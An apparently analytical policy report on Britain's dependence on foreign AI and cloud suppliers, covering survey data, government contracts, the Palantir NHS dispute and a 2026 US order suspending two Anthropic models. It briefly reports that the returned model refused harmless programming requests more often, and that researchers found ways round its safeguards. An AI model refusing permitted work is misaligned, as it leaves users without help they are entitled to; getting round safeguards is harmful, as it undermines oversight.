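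Approval has several conditions. Britain already meets one, an EU decision that its data-protection law is adequate. It would also have to show that it cannot force a provider to interrupt service or apply sanctions that European law does not accept. Britain sets its own sanctions, so the Commission would have to decide whether they were a problem. The Commission says it discussed its options with Britain, Japan and Switzerland while preparing the Act, but it has not promised approval to any of them.

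Another condition is that European companies get equal access to the associated country's public contracts for cloud services. Building British could therefore conflict with joining allies. If ministers reserved cloud contracts for British firms, as Bracken suggested in 2025 for British AI, they might shut those firms out of a much larger market. The Bennett School wants a coalition on standards, but it also wants a rising share of public AI purchases to go to domestic companies, and coalition partners might ask why their own companies should be excluded.

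Approval would also bring fewer jobs to Britain than it might seem. A level 3 provider must keep its servers and staff in the EU and employ EU citizens, so a London company would need a separate European operation. The joint purchasing scheme could admit public bodies from EU candidate countries and from the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland, but Britain belongs to neither group.

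British public bodies could still use whatever the EU makes public. They could download software from the open-source catalogue and consult the register of graded cloud services before buying. Ministers could also copy the review of public services into British law without joining any EU scheme.

### What the British public wants

Public opinion seems to favour less dependence, though not necessarily through Europe. Cawley reported on 17 November that most British people now see dependence on technology as a national security issue (*'Digital sovereignty should be about choice, not walls'*, 2026). People who hold that view may still disagree about the remedy or be unwilling to pay for one.

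More detailed polling by the research company Focaldata found consistent support for limiting foreign ownership of digital infrastructure and for national rules free of major influence from either the United States or the European Union. Those preferences fit the campaign to build British better than they fit the coalition IPPR wants, in which Britain would have to accept some rules made jointly with others. They also differ from Brock's view that origin should matter little.

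Focaldata also concluded that these preferences affected voting behaviour more than views on migration, climate change or the NHS did. This is hard to believe as a prediction about an election. Clement-Jones, who cites the research with approval, says few voters could define digital sovereignty. People may choose firmly between policies a pollster describes to them and still base their vote on waiting lists and prices.

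### Cory Doctorow's objection

The writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow thinks the debate has its priorities wrong. In *Load-bearing* (Doctorow, October 2026), he compared a country's technology to the posts inside the walls of an old house, some of which hold nothing up. He asked what would collapse if every chatbot were removed from Britain, Canada, the EU or the United States. "Nothing important," he answered, since public bodies would keep working and firms would keep trading. But he wrote that every ministry would collapse if it lost Microsoft's office software.

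He concludes that digital sovereignty is a real and urgent issue but has nothing to do with AI, and that politicians use the phrase as cover for building data centres. As evidence of the danger, he cites the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who lost his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him.

Doctorow's test is good because it measures a dependency by the damage its loss would do rather than by how advanced the technology is. It also supports the Open Rights Group's priorities. Open-source replacements for email and office software already exist, as Schleswig-Holstein's migration showed, so a government could reduce a large present risk without inventing anything new.

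But he goes too far in saying AI has nothing to do with sovereignty. Chatbots are only one use of it, and a bank that relies on AI to detect fraud would notice if it vanished. The test also measures only what a country depends on now. Ballesteros, Laux and Lundblad (2026), in *Why Europe Needs Two Kinds of Digital Sovereignty*, distinguish between securing existing technology and developing what comes next, and ask whether Europe would still be debating cloud dependence if it had invested earlier. They suggest that some public research grants should require teams to show how their systems would work if they lost access to a foreign model or chip supply.

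A public body could apply the same requirement to the AI it buys. Doctorow is right about any council whose staff can still process benefit claims when the AI is switched off, but not about one that has already dismissed the staff who knew how.

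## How much of the AI in British businesses and public services is foreign

Doctorow asked what would collapse if a technology vanished. Answering that for Britain requires knowing which AI its organisations use and who supplies it, but there is no official figure for the foreign share. The best evidence on businesses is a government survey that covers whether they use AI and how they got it, but not who made it. The evidence on public services is scattered across contracts, announcements and parliamentary inquiries.

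### What the official survey counted

The figures City AM printed beside Bracken's warning come from the Business Insights and Conditions Survey, a voluntary questionnaire that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) sends to companies every fortnight. Between 15 and 28 June 2026, about 35 per cent of businesses with at least ten employees reported using AI, up from about 12 per cent in September 2023. The share was 49 per cent among businesses with 250 or more employees and 28 per cent among those with fewer than ten. The ONS excludes the smallest businesses from its headline figure because their replies are weighted so heavily that a few can distort the total.

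The ONS gives businesses a list of AI technologies and counts any business that uses at least one as an AI user. In June, 18 per cent used large language models, 16 per cent used AI to create images or other visual content, 12 per cent used machine learning to process data, and 6 per cent used it to process images. A factory whose own camera system spots faulty parts therefore counts the same as a law firm that drafts letters with ChatGPT. Only about half of the businesses using AI (18 in every 35) reported using language models, which are at the centre of the argument about American suppliers.

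The number of businesses that answered is not quite clear. The ONS gives a response rate of 26.7 per cent, with "38,637 businesses responding". If that many replied, the ONS must have asked about 145,000. The survey normally goes to about 39,000, so 38,637 is more likely to be the number asked, which would mean about 10,300 replied. Either number of replies is large enough to keep chance errors small. A bigger worry is that almost three quarters of the businesses asked did not answer, and they may use AI more or less than those that did. ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) labels the results "official statistics in development".

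The survey also leaves out finance and insurance, energy supply, agriculture, public administration, and publicly provided health and education. The 35 per cent therefore excludes banks, power companies and hospitals, where losing a supplier could do the most harm. Including banks and insurers would probably raise the total, because finance and real estate was among the sectors with the highest adoption in the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*.

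Other surveys give very different totals. In the government's research, 80 per cent of businesses neither used AI nor planned to, and another 5 per cent only planned to, which leaves roughly 15 per cent using it. The ONS cites an American working paper, based on a survey of senior executives, in which 71 per cent of British firms used at least one AI technology. The results differ partly because the surveys were done at different times and covered firms of different sizes. They also depend on who answers, since an executive may count a trial in one department that a manager elsewhere in the firm has never heard of.

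Employers may also not know which AI tools their staff use. In a separate ONS survey, 55 per cent of working people said they used AI for work or education. Part of that is study or private use, but some employees are probably using chatbots that their employer did not choose and could not list among the suppliers it depends on.

### Most firms use AI lightly

Of businesses with at least ten employees, 35 per cent use AI, but only 10 per cent of those users told the ONS that they used it extensively. That is about 3.5 per cent of all businesses of that size. The average number of AI technologies per business using AI has risen only from about 1.4 to 1.6 since 2023, even though the share of businesses using AI has almost tripled. The ONS concludes that AI has probably not transformed most of the firms that have adopted it.

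AI use also varies by industry, from 13 per cent of construction businesses to 58 per cent of those in information and communication. Losing access to AI might force a software company to stop selling a product, whereas a builder would probably go back to writing quotations by hand.

These figures support City AM's wording "risks becoming" better than they support its headline. But the ONS first asked about the extent of use in June and treats the answers as early indications. Large businesses were much more likely than small ones to say they did not know, so the survey is least informative about the companies whose failure would affect the most people.

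### How many firms build their own

Koopman also reported that 45 per cent of businesses using AI relied on free software, 43 per cent bought external or ready-made software, and 12 per cent developed their own. These groups overlap even though the percentages add up to 100, because the ONS let businesses choose more than one answer and left "other" and "not sure" out of the published results. The overlap is visible in the retail figures in Compare the Cloud's *Nearly half of AI-using retailers now deploy it for operations*, which add up to 100.8 per cent: 53.6 per cent used free tools, 41.3 per cent bought software and 5.9 per cent built their own.

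If 35 per cent of businesses use AI and 12 per cent of those build their own, then about 4 per cent of all businesses build their own (0.12 × 35 = 4.2). This estimate is rough because the ONS also put the question to businesses that were unsure whether they used AI. If a further 10 per cent of businesses were unsure, for example, the figure would be 5.4 per cent (0.12 × 45 = 5.4).

Koopman wrote that relatively little of the technology "is being built in-house, or in the UK at all". The survey supports the claim about in-house development but not the one about Britain, because it had no question about where suppliers were based. A company that buys training videos from Synthesia, which is British, is in the 43 per cent. A company that wrote a short program that sends its customers' questions to an American model could reasonably say it had developed its own AI, though it would lose the tool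 if the American company withdrew.

AI built in-house is probably less dependent on outside suppliers in a factory than in an office. The ONS found that 14.9 per cent of manufacturers using AI had built their own, and the government's earlier research found in-house development more common among users of machine learning. A manufacturer can train a small model on its own measurements and run it on its own computers. That is much harder to do with a language model, so most writing tools built in-house are likely to use someone else's model.

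### What the ONS infers about American suppliers

On the day City AM published Bracken's warning, the statisticians set out how they hope to measure AI's part in the economy. As Koopman reported, they noted that the leading providers of foundation models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are American, so British companies probably license much of the technology they use instead of owning it. She made the same point about most of the specialist chips. The inference is reasonable given who leads the market, but it isn't based on a count of licences.

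The ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* says that it does not contain official statistics and that nobody can yet fully isolate AI's effect on the economy. Residency and economic ownership are two of the unsolved problems. National accounts record activity according to where a business operates, not who owns it. If the London subsidiary of an American company sells a British firm a year's access to a model, part of the sale may count as British output even though the parent company owns the model. The ONS aims to decide by March 2027 whether a separate account for AI is feasible and worthwhile.

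The same problem affects the government's favourite figures on the British AI industry. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* estimated the industry's revenue at £23.9bn. That was more than double the £10.6bn of 2022, according to the Economics Observatory's *The rise of artificial intelligence*, which also puts employment above 86,000. But companies that specialise in AI earned £4.9bn of the revenue, about a fifth. The rest went to companies that also sell other things, and Amazon, Google DeepMind, IBM and Meta added the most revenue and jobs during the year. A large part of Britain's AI industry therefore consists of the British operations of American companies.

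British companies can still do well by building on foreign technology. Andy Bruce of Reuters reported in August that the output of computer programming and consultancy grew by 3.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, while investment in computer hardware surged. The wider information and communications sector provided almost half of the economy's 0.4 per cent growth. Some of those programmers probably earn their living by adapting American models for British customers, which makes the country richer but also more dependent on foreign AI.

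### The cloud services underneath

Britain's cloud market is at least as concentrated as the world's. The Competition and Markets Authority found, in an inquiry that ended in July 2025, that Amazon and Microsoft each took between 30 and 40 per cent of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure. Their combined share was therefore between 60 and 80 per cent, whereas worldwide Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have almost two thirds.

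The regulator also found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider each year. It blamed the fees that providers charge for moving data out and the technical differences between their services. It objected to Microsoft charging more for some of its software when customers run it on a competitor's cloud. The fees and technical barriers make it likely that some customers are staying reluctantly, though the low rate of switching could also mean that customers are satisfied.

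The inquiry recommended that the authority consider giving both companies "strategic market status", a legal designation that lets the authority set rules for how a powerful technology company behaves. Such rules could make it cheaper to leave Amazon. They would do less for sovereignty, since many customers who left would go to Microsoft or Google.

Many organisations do not know how exposed they are. The House of Lords Library cites a claim by Civo, a British cloud company, that only 35 per cent of British organisations are completely clear about where their data is and which country's law governs it. Civo competes with the American providers and would gain if customers worried more about this. But a business that uses a dozen online services may well not know where each stores its data, because each may rent space from another company.

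### Who supplies the government's AI

The government spends £26bn a year on digital technology, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Nobody can say how much of it goes to foreign companies, though individual systems are easier to trace. At one of the committee's hearings, its chair, Chi Onwurah, pointed out that the Treasury's purchasing figures do not separate technology from everything else, so MPs had to rely on market intelligence.

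In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, starting with advice for jobseekers. The government controls the website and its guidance, but Anthropic controls the model that turns that guidance into answers. Anthropic's engineers were to work beside Government Digital Service staff so that civil servants could later maintain the assistant. That would give the government some of the capacity that Bracken's book recommends, though maintaining an assistant is a much smaller job than making its model.

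The Government Digital Service had built an earlier experiment, GOV.UK Chat, on a model from OpenAI. The two projects differ, so the government did not simply switch suppliers, but its use of two American companies suggests that its engineers can work with more than one supplier.

Civil servants also have a set of tools called Humphrey, which the government introduced in January 2025. One sorts the public's replies to consultations, another takes minutes of meetings and a third searches parliamentary debates. The government's own AI team wrote the tools, but the *Guardian* reported in June 2025 that they used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Like the council's garden-waste chatbot, Humphrey is a British application that depends on American models. Using models from three companies gives it some protection if one of them withdraws.

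Microsoft's Copilot assistant is different because it works inside the email and word-processing programs that officials already use. The government tried it with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024. A department could drop Copilot quite easily, but a rival's assistant would need access to the same documents and calendars, which are in Microsoft's systems. Because Microsoft already supplies the office software, it has an advantage in selling AI, even if another company has a better model.

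Turobov (2025) says in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* that when a government department or a National Health Service (NHS) trust adopts AI, it increasingly does so through a single foreign supplier's platform. He gives no count, and Humphrey is at least a partial exception. But he makes a good case that the government needs the right to inspect "hundreds of deployed systems", since the few that reach the newspapers may not be typical. A hospital's scan-reading software or a council's tool for assessing benefit claims could contain a foreign model without even the buyer knowing.

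### What the agreements with AI companies promise

The government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. Both companies agreed to explore uses of their models in public services and to work with the AI Security Institute. OpenAI also said it would look at investing in British data centres. The government agreed to help find uses for the technology.

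Both documents are voluntary and not legally binding, so they do not oblige the companies to keep supplying a model, hold their prices or give notice before withdrawing, nor do they oblige the government to buy anything. They are much weaker than the multi-year agreements that the Tony Blair Institute recommends. Any firm promises would have to be in the contracts under which departments buy particular services.

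This also limits the harm the memoranda can do. The government can sign similar documents with as many companies as it likes and withdraw from all of them. But dependence could still grow gradually if officials test ideas mainly with the two companies whose staff are already helping them. They would write their prompts and tests for those companies' models, putting rivals at a disadvantage when the real contract comes up. The £200m of credits that OpenAI and Anthropic offered at the Budget could have the same effect.

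Agreements between governments can be fragile too. Washington suspended the Technology Prosperity Deal in December 2025, when it was three months old. The deal came with promised investments, including £5bn from Google's parent company. When later questioned in Parliament, the British government said ministers were still discussing the deal.

### "Rewiring the state"

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Rewiring the state* on 3 June 2026, nine days before the American order that led to the June suspension. The report is mainly about whether the government can deliver its promised "truly digital state". The committee found no clear delivery plan, according to Local Government Lawyer, and said the Government Digital Service's move into the technology department had "hamstrung" progress. The government moved the service again within two months of the report.

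The committee asked for a cabinet-level minister to lead digital reform across government and a chief digital officer with the rank of permanent secretary, the most senior grade in the civil service. These requests are also relevant to dealings with foreign suppliers, because a department negotiating alone with Microsoft is a much smaller customer than the whole state.

MPs called for a "period of over-correction" to break supplier lock-in and build up a British cloud industry, according to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*. Departments would have to put contracts out to competition again instead of renewing them, and would use open-source standards.

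Competition alone might not change much. In year 7, the invented department with a £10m system would have to spend £9m on switching suppliers to save £8m, so the existing supplier would win a fair contest. To over-correct, the department would have to choose the rival anyway and lose £1m. That could be worthwhile if the new supplier then kept prices down for other departments, but the Treasury would see the loss immediately and the benefit much later, if at all.

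The committee's evidence of lock-in is testimony and a list of obstacles to leaving. It doesn't include a count of how often departments would have been better off switching. Some of the research the committee used also argues for the same policies. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Bennett research referenced in House of Commons report* (2026) notes that the committee drew on Turobov's work, so that work and the committee's report should not count as independent evidence.

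In *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision*, Onwurah asks the government to define technology sovereignty for the public sector and to say where it needs its own capabilities. The Business and Trade Committee and the government's science advisers have asked for much the same thing. The government could do this more easily if the Treasury first found out what departments buy and from whom.

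### The dispute over Palantir

Palantir, an American data company, runs the NHS Federated Data Platform. The Next Web's *UK committee urges break clause on Palantir’s £330M NHS data contract* describes the platform as an AI-enabled system for linking health data across services in England and supporting clinical decisions. Hospitals often keep their waiting lists, operating-theatre timetables and bed records in separate systems. Staff who can see them together can spot an empty theatre slot and call in a patient who is ready for surgery.

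The committee called Palantir's growing role in the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness". The Stack's *Palantir "a point of weakness" say MPs calling to cut NHS ties* reported that the committee wants the government to use a break clause in February 2027 to end the £330m contract and then try to replace the platform with a British one. The MPs asked for a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026.

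Many of the committee's objections concern Palantir itself more than foreign suppliers in general. The committee cited Palantir's software for the American military and immigration services, a co-founder's criticism of the idea of a national health service, and a company manifesto that made political arguments. Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British and European business, had defended the company before MPs in July 2025, in a hearing recorded in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Digital centre of government* (2025). The committee later said the manifesto undermined his testimony.

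A mismatch of values is a reason to leave a supplier, even one that is easy to replace, and some patients may refuse to share their data with a company they distrust. But the mismatch doesn't show that Britain depends on the supplier. The committee said Palantir was "far from the only company" able to provide this kind of software. If so, Britain has more choice here than in frontier models.

The NHS may still find it hard to leave this platform, because a new supplier would have to reconnect the records of every hospital that has joined. Leaving will cost more as more hospitals join, which is the best argument for using the break clause.

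The NHS defends the platform by crediting it with helping to deliver faster cancer diagnoses and about 110,000 extra operations, according to Particle's *UK MPs Find Palantir an Unacceptable Weakness in Public Sector*. We can't judge that number without knowing how many operations the same hospitals would have done without the platform, or with a competitor's. If the number is right, the platform is useful, but a different supplier's might have done as well. In that case, a badly managed exit could also mean that patients miss out on operations.

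An exit plan published at the end of December would leave about two months before the break clause, far too little time to build and test a replacement. The government could give notice and pay Palantir to keep the platform running during the change, but the company would know that the government had no alternative in the meantime. The seven-year contract was awarded in 2023, so Palantir could stay until about 2030 if the government does not use the break clause.

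The government's reply to the committee was due on 20 July, but select committees cannot force ministers to accept their recommendations. The Liberal Democrats want the government to use the clause. Nation.Cymru's *MPs warn Palantir’s role in public services is ‘unacceptable point of weakness’* reports that the party's technology spokesperson, Victoria Collins, called handing NHS data to American companies "reckless" and asked ministers to back British technology.

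McCluggage, a former director of IT strategy in government, argues in *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem* that MPs chose the wrong target. He thinks the government's dependence on the software "on every civil servant's desktop" matters more. The spending figures support his view, since Palantir's NHS contract costs about £47m a year when spread over seven years, less than 0.2 per cent of the £26bn that the government spends on digital technology. Spending is a poor measure of risk, because a cheap system can be vital, but dependence on Microsoft is also greater by other measures. Few officials could do their jobs for a week without email and documents, whereas most could manage without Palantir.

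### What would stop if one supplier left

The table shows the likely effects, based on how the systems are built, if one company stopped serving British customers overnight while all its competitors carried on.

| System | Supplier that leaves | Likely effect on the first day | What recovery would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small firm's occasional use of a chatbot | OpenAI | Carries on | Staff open a competitor's chatbot |
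| A factory's own fault-detection model on its own computers | Any AI company | Carries on | Nothing |
| A product built on one commercial model | The model's developer | Stops, unless the firm has a tested fallback | New prompts and tests, taking days or months |
| Humphrey | OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | Some tools stop or get worse | Moving them to the other companies' models |
| The GOV.UK assistant | Anthropic | The assistant stops but the website carries on | Another model and a new round of safety tests |
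| The NHS data platform | Palantir | Hospitals treat patients but plan less well | New software and new connections to each hospital's records |
| Email and documents in government | Microsoft | Much office work stops | A migration lasting years |
| A service hosted entirely on one cloud | Amazon or Microsoft | Stops | A copy on another cloud, if one exists |

The most serious losses are in ordinary software and cloud services. A chatbot or AI assistant is usually added to something that already worked, and the older way still exists. This supports Doctorow's view of the present, but use of AI has almost tripled in under three years, so more employers will be tempted to dismiss the staff who know the older way.

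A factory that runs its own model in a data centre rented from Amazon still depends on Amazon, even though it doesn't need OpenAI. The Google Cloud failure disrupted British banks and courts, although Google has a much smaller share of the British market than Amazon or Microsoft. To know its real exposure, an organisation has to trace each important service down to the data centre, and Civo's figures suggest that most have not.

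The amount of notice also matters a great deal. With a year's warning, a department could move the GOV.UK assistant to another model, and the NHS could at least start to replace its data platform. Even a year would probably not be enough to replace Microsoft throughout government. The case for starting with Palantir therefore rests mainly on timing, because in February 2027 the government can leave that contract on agreed terms, before more hospitals have built their routines around the platform.

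## Whether a foreign government could cut Britain off

Most British users of AI could cope with losing one supplier by switching to another. But if several suppliers are subject to the same government, that government could block the alternatives too. This was mostly a theoretical worry until June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. British customers lost access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and foreign users of Mythos 5 lost access for longer.

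### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was on sale to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer networks.

On Friday 12 June, at 5.21pm in Washington and 10.21pm in London, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. The order made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to respond, according to Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*. It withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying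 Fable 5* (2026). Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

The US government worried that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find weaknesses in software, after Amazon researchers reported a way to do so. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same weaknesses. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix or withdraw the model and that he had declined.

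Anthropic and the US government had been in dispute for months. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal judge found that the government's measures in that dispute looked designed to punish the company. It is therefore hard to tell how far security motivated the June order, but British customers would have lost the models whatever the motive.

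Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend asking for an exemption. A source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Insiders expected Trump to lift the restriction for everyone instead, and they were broadly right. On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still working with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

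The US attached conditions when it lifted its restrictions on the models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the US government on rules for future models and report malicious activity. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Fable 5 was also more cautious when it returned, and blocked harmless programming requests more often. British customers therefore got back a slightly different product, on terms their government had no part in setting.

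### What British users lost

The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had been using the model for vital research when they lost access overnight. He named none of them in the remarks SiliconANGLE reported. The Next Web wrote that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers found their tools disabled, but it gave no source or example.

Key thought the disruption was minimal because Fable 5 had been available for only a few days. The dates support her, since a hospital would normally test software for months before relying on it to treat patients. A hospital using Fable 5 on 12 June was probably running a trial or a research project. Losing two and a half weeks of research does real harm, but much less than losing a tool that doctors already depend on.

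Some companies may have depended on Fable 5 without deciding to, because their software automatically adopts the newest model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned such customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A product that moved to Fable 5 on the Tuesday could have failed on the Friday night. Once somebody noticed the fault, the repair should have been quick, because the owner could have switched back to the model used on the Monday, with prompts and tests that still worked.

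At least one company, Legion Legaltech, sued the US government in Washington over the ban. Nobody seems to have published a comparable account from a named British hospital or firm. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the ban had direct implications for defence because the best models now help to run drones and protect networks. His point explains why a longer ban would matter, but it isn't evidence that a British system failed in June.

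The AI Security Institute had been testing Fable 5. On the day of its release, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's efforts to break models' safeguards, announced that his team had found a way round some of Fable 5's within hours of getting access. The order covered foreign officials as well as foreign customers, so the institute presumably lost access too, which would have interrupted its work on the problem that worried Washington.

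American companies lost access to Fable 5 too, so their British rivals did not fall behind. But from 26 June, some American organisations could use Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems while British ones still could not. Key feared that if this became common, British technology companies would always lag behind, and American companies would have less reason to hire people in London.

### The law that Washington used

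Export controls were designed for physical goods, such as chips and machine tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Using the letter made the order very quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

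The order covered both sending the models abroad and "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to the foreigner's home country, so the order could apply to Anthropic's own foreign staff in California.

It is much less clear that a customer of a hosted model receives any technology. When someone in London types a question, a data centre abroad runs the model and sends back an answer, but the model's parameters stay where they are. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* calls this "access to capability rather than possession of technology". The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone does not count as receiving a technology, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

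The department could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities without seeing its parameters, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a process known as distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, which does not obviously apply to a hospital in Leeds, and on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible but the facts unclear (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

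These doubts did not protect anyone in Britain. Anthropic obeyed the order before disputing it. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. An AI company that needs the US government's goodwill is unlikely to keep serving foreigners while a judge decides whether it may.

Washington could enforce the order easily because Anthropic ran the models itself. Bristows, in *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* (2026), contrasts this with the 1990s, when the United States tried to stop exports of strong encryption. Copies of the software spread around the world anyway, and the controls mainly hurt American companies. By contrast, customers had no copy of Fable 5 to pass on. Anthropic also sold the model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it became unavailable there too. Running it in a British data centre would not have helped, because the order depended on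 the user's nationality, not the location of the machines.

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski's paper *Sovereign by necessity?* suggests running frontier AI locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch", according to the University of Surrey's press release *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026). This would work best if British organisations held the models' parameters. But giving a foreigner the parameters is much more clearly an export than answering a foreigner's question, so Washington would have firmer legal grounds for blocking the transfer, though it would struggle more to take the model back later.

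Contracts offer little protection against a cutoff. According to Bristows, AI companies' standard terms often treat a government order as an event beyond the supplier's control, so the supplier is excused but the customer usually still has to pay. A large customer may be able to negotiate proper notice, a lower fee if it has to use a weaker model, or the right to leave without a penalty.

### Restrictions before release

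Before lifting the June order, the US government for the first time asked an American AI company to restrict a model that had not yet launched. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that officials had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a few partners they had approved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. He also made clear that he did not want this to become the normal way of releasing models.

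OpenAI agreed to the request without an export-control order, and GPT-5.6 was generally available by late July. For a British customer, this kind of delay is less disruptive than a withdrawal because existing services keep working. But it could happen more often, since officials need only ask. Foreign governments also can't easily predict these delays, because the White House is showing its framework for evaluating advanced models only to the companies taking part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that decision in August.

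In September the restrictions extended to the AI Security Institute. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without giving it to the institute. The *Financial Times*, cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

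Two weeks later, Politico explained why, reporting that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg. An American official justified the request by saying "they're American companies". The timing mattered because both firms had just launched new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

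IPPR was therefore right to write in November that the United States had asked laboratories to hold back new models from the institute, but its summary omitted that Washington had reportedly dropped the request a month earlier. *The Telegraph* first reported this on 11 October, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried a Reuters account the next day. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) credited lobbying by Narayan for the reversal.

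The September measure was a White House request that the companies wait until its own tests were complete, so Butcher's term for it, a "ban", is too strong. Even so, a delay of a few weeks can defeat the purpose of the institute's testing, which is to let developers fix problems before a model reaches the public. If the institute gets a model only after launch, it can still warn people, but they may already be using it.

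Britain failed to win an exemption in June and apparently succeeded in October. The second request was easier to grant because it covered a few dozen government testers rather than millions of foreign customers. Lobbying may therefore win exemptions more easily for British officials than for British businesses.

### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

Sanctions can cut people off from services they have used for years. In 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and he lost access to his Microsoft email. The White House accused the court of "illegitimate and baseless actions" against America and Israel.

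Microsoft said it never suspended its services to the court, according to the House of Lords Library, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official". This is consistent with Khan losing his email account, because his colleagues could have kept theirs. The statement does not make clear who disconnected him. The case shows that American sanctions can leave a foreign official without the tools he needs for his job, but campaigners would be wrong to cite it as proof that Washington cut off a whole institution.

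The United States has since sanctioned more of the court's staff, bringing the total to 11, including eight judges. American companies that serve them risk fines, and the companies' employees risk prison. Kimberly Prost, a judge from Canada, reportedly lost her Google and Amazon accounts. Canada is a close American ally, so a British official could in principle be treated the same way.

Sanctions on a few people would not stop a British ministry from working, though its staff might become more careful about offending the US government. Sanctions on the ministry itself would be far more serious, but the United States has done nothing like that to an ally's government in this dispute.

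Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend services in Europe, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Customers would have a well-funded ally with a strong commercial reason to win, but their email could still stop working during the case. Anthropic disagreed with the order it received in June, and its customers still lost access to the models that evening.

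### What the CLOUD Act allows

Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities with a warrant or similar legal order can demand data that an American company holds in Britain. This problem is separate from losing access to a service. Civo, the British cloud company, points out that providers have no legal duty to tell the customer about a request. A council might therefore never learn that investigators had read its files.

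The "sovereign" cloud services that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell in Europe can protect data from some foreign laws and may reassure people about who runs the machines. But the CLOUD Act applies to American companies wherever they store data, so keeping data in Slough doesn't protect it from the act if the data centre's American owner can still read it.

Customers can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys. This is harder with AI, because a hosted model normally needs unencrypted text to answer a question. The council could encrypt its archive of benefit claims, but it would have to decrypt each claim it wanted an American model to assess.

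In March 2026 an MP asked the government about the risk. Ian Murray, then a technology minister, replied that his department had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act meant for British government data. He added that public bodies must protect personal data when it goes abroad, and that Britain had considered American access laws, including the CLOUD Act, before approving certain transfers to the United States.

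That approval covers only personal data, and some of the government's most sensitive files, such as the plan of a power station's computer network, may contain none. Ministers also can't learn from it how much of their data American companies hold. The government may be right that the risk is acceptable, but it has no good way of knowing without an assessment.

### Pressure short of a cut-off

The US government can put pressure on Britain without cutting it off, as it has reportedly done over the Online Safety Act and the digital services tax. Trump reportedly threatened a "big tariff" in April, and has also threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any country that brings in a digital services tax. It is unclear how the second threat would affect Britain, which already has such a tax.

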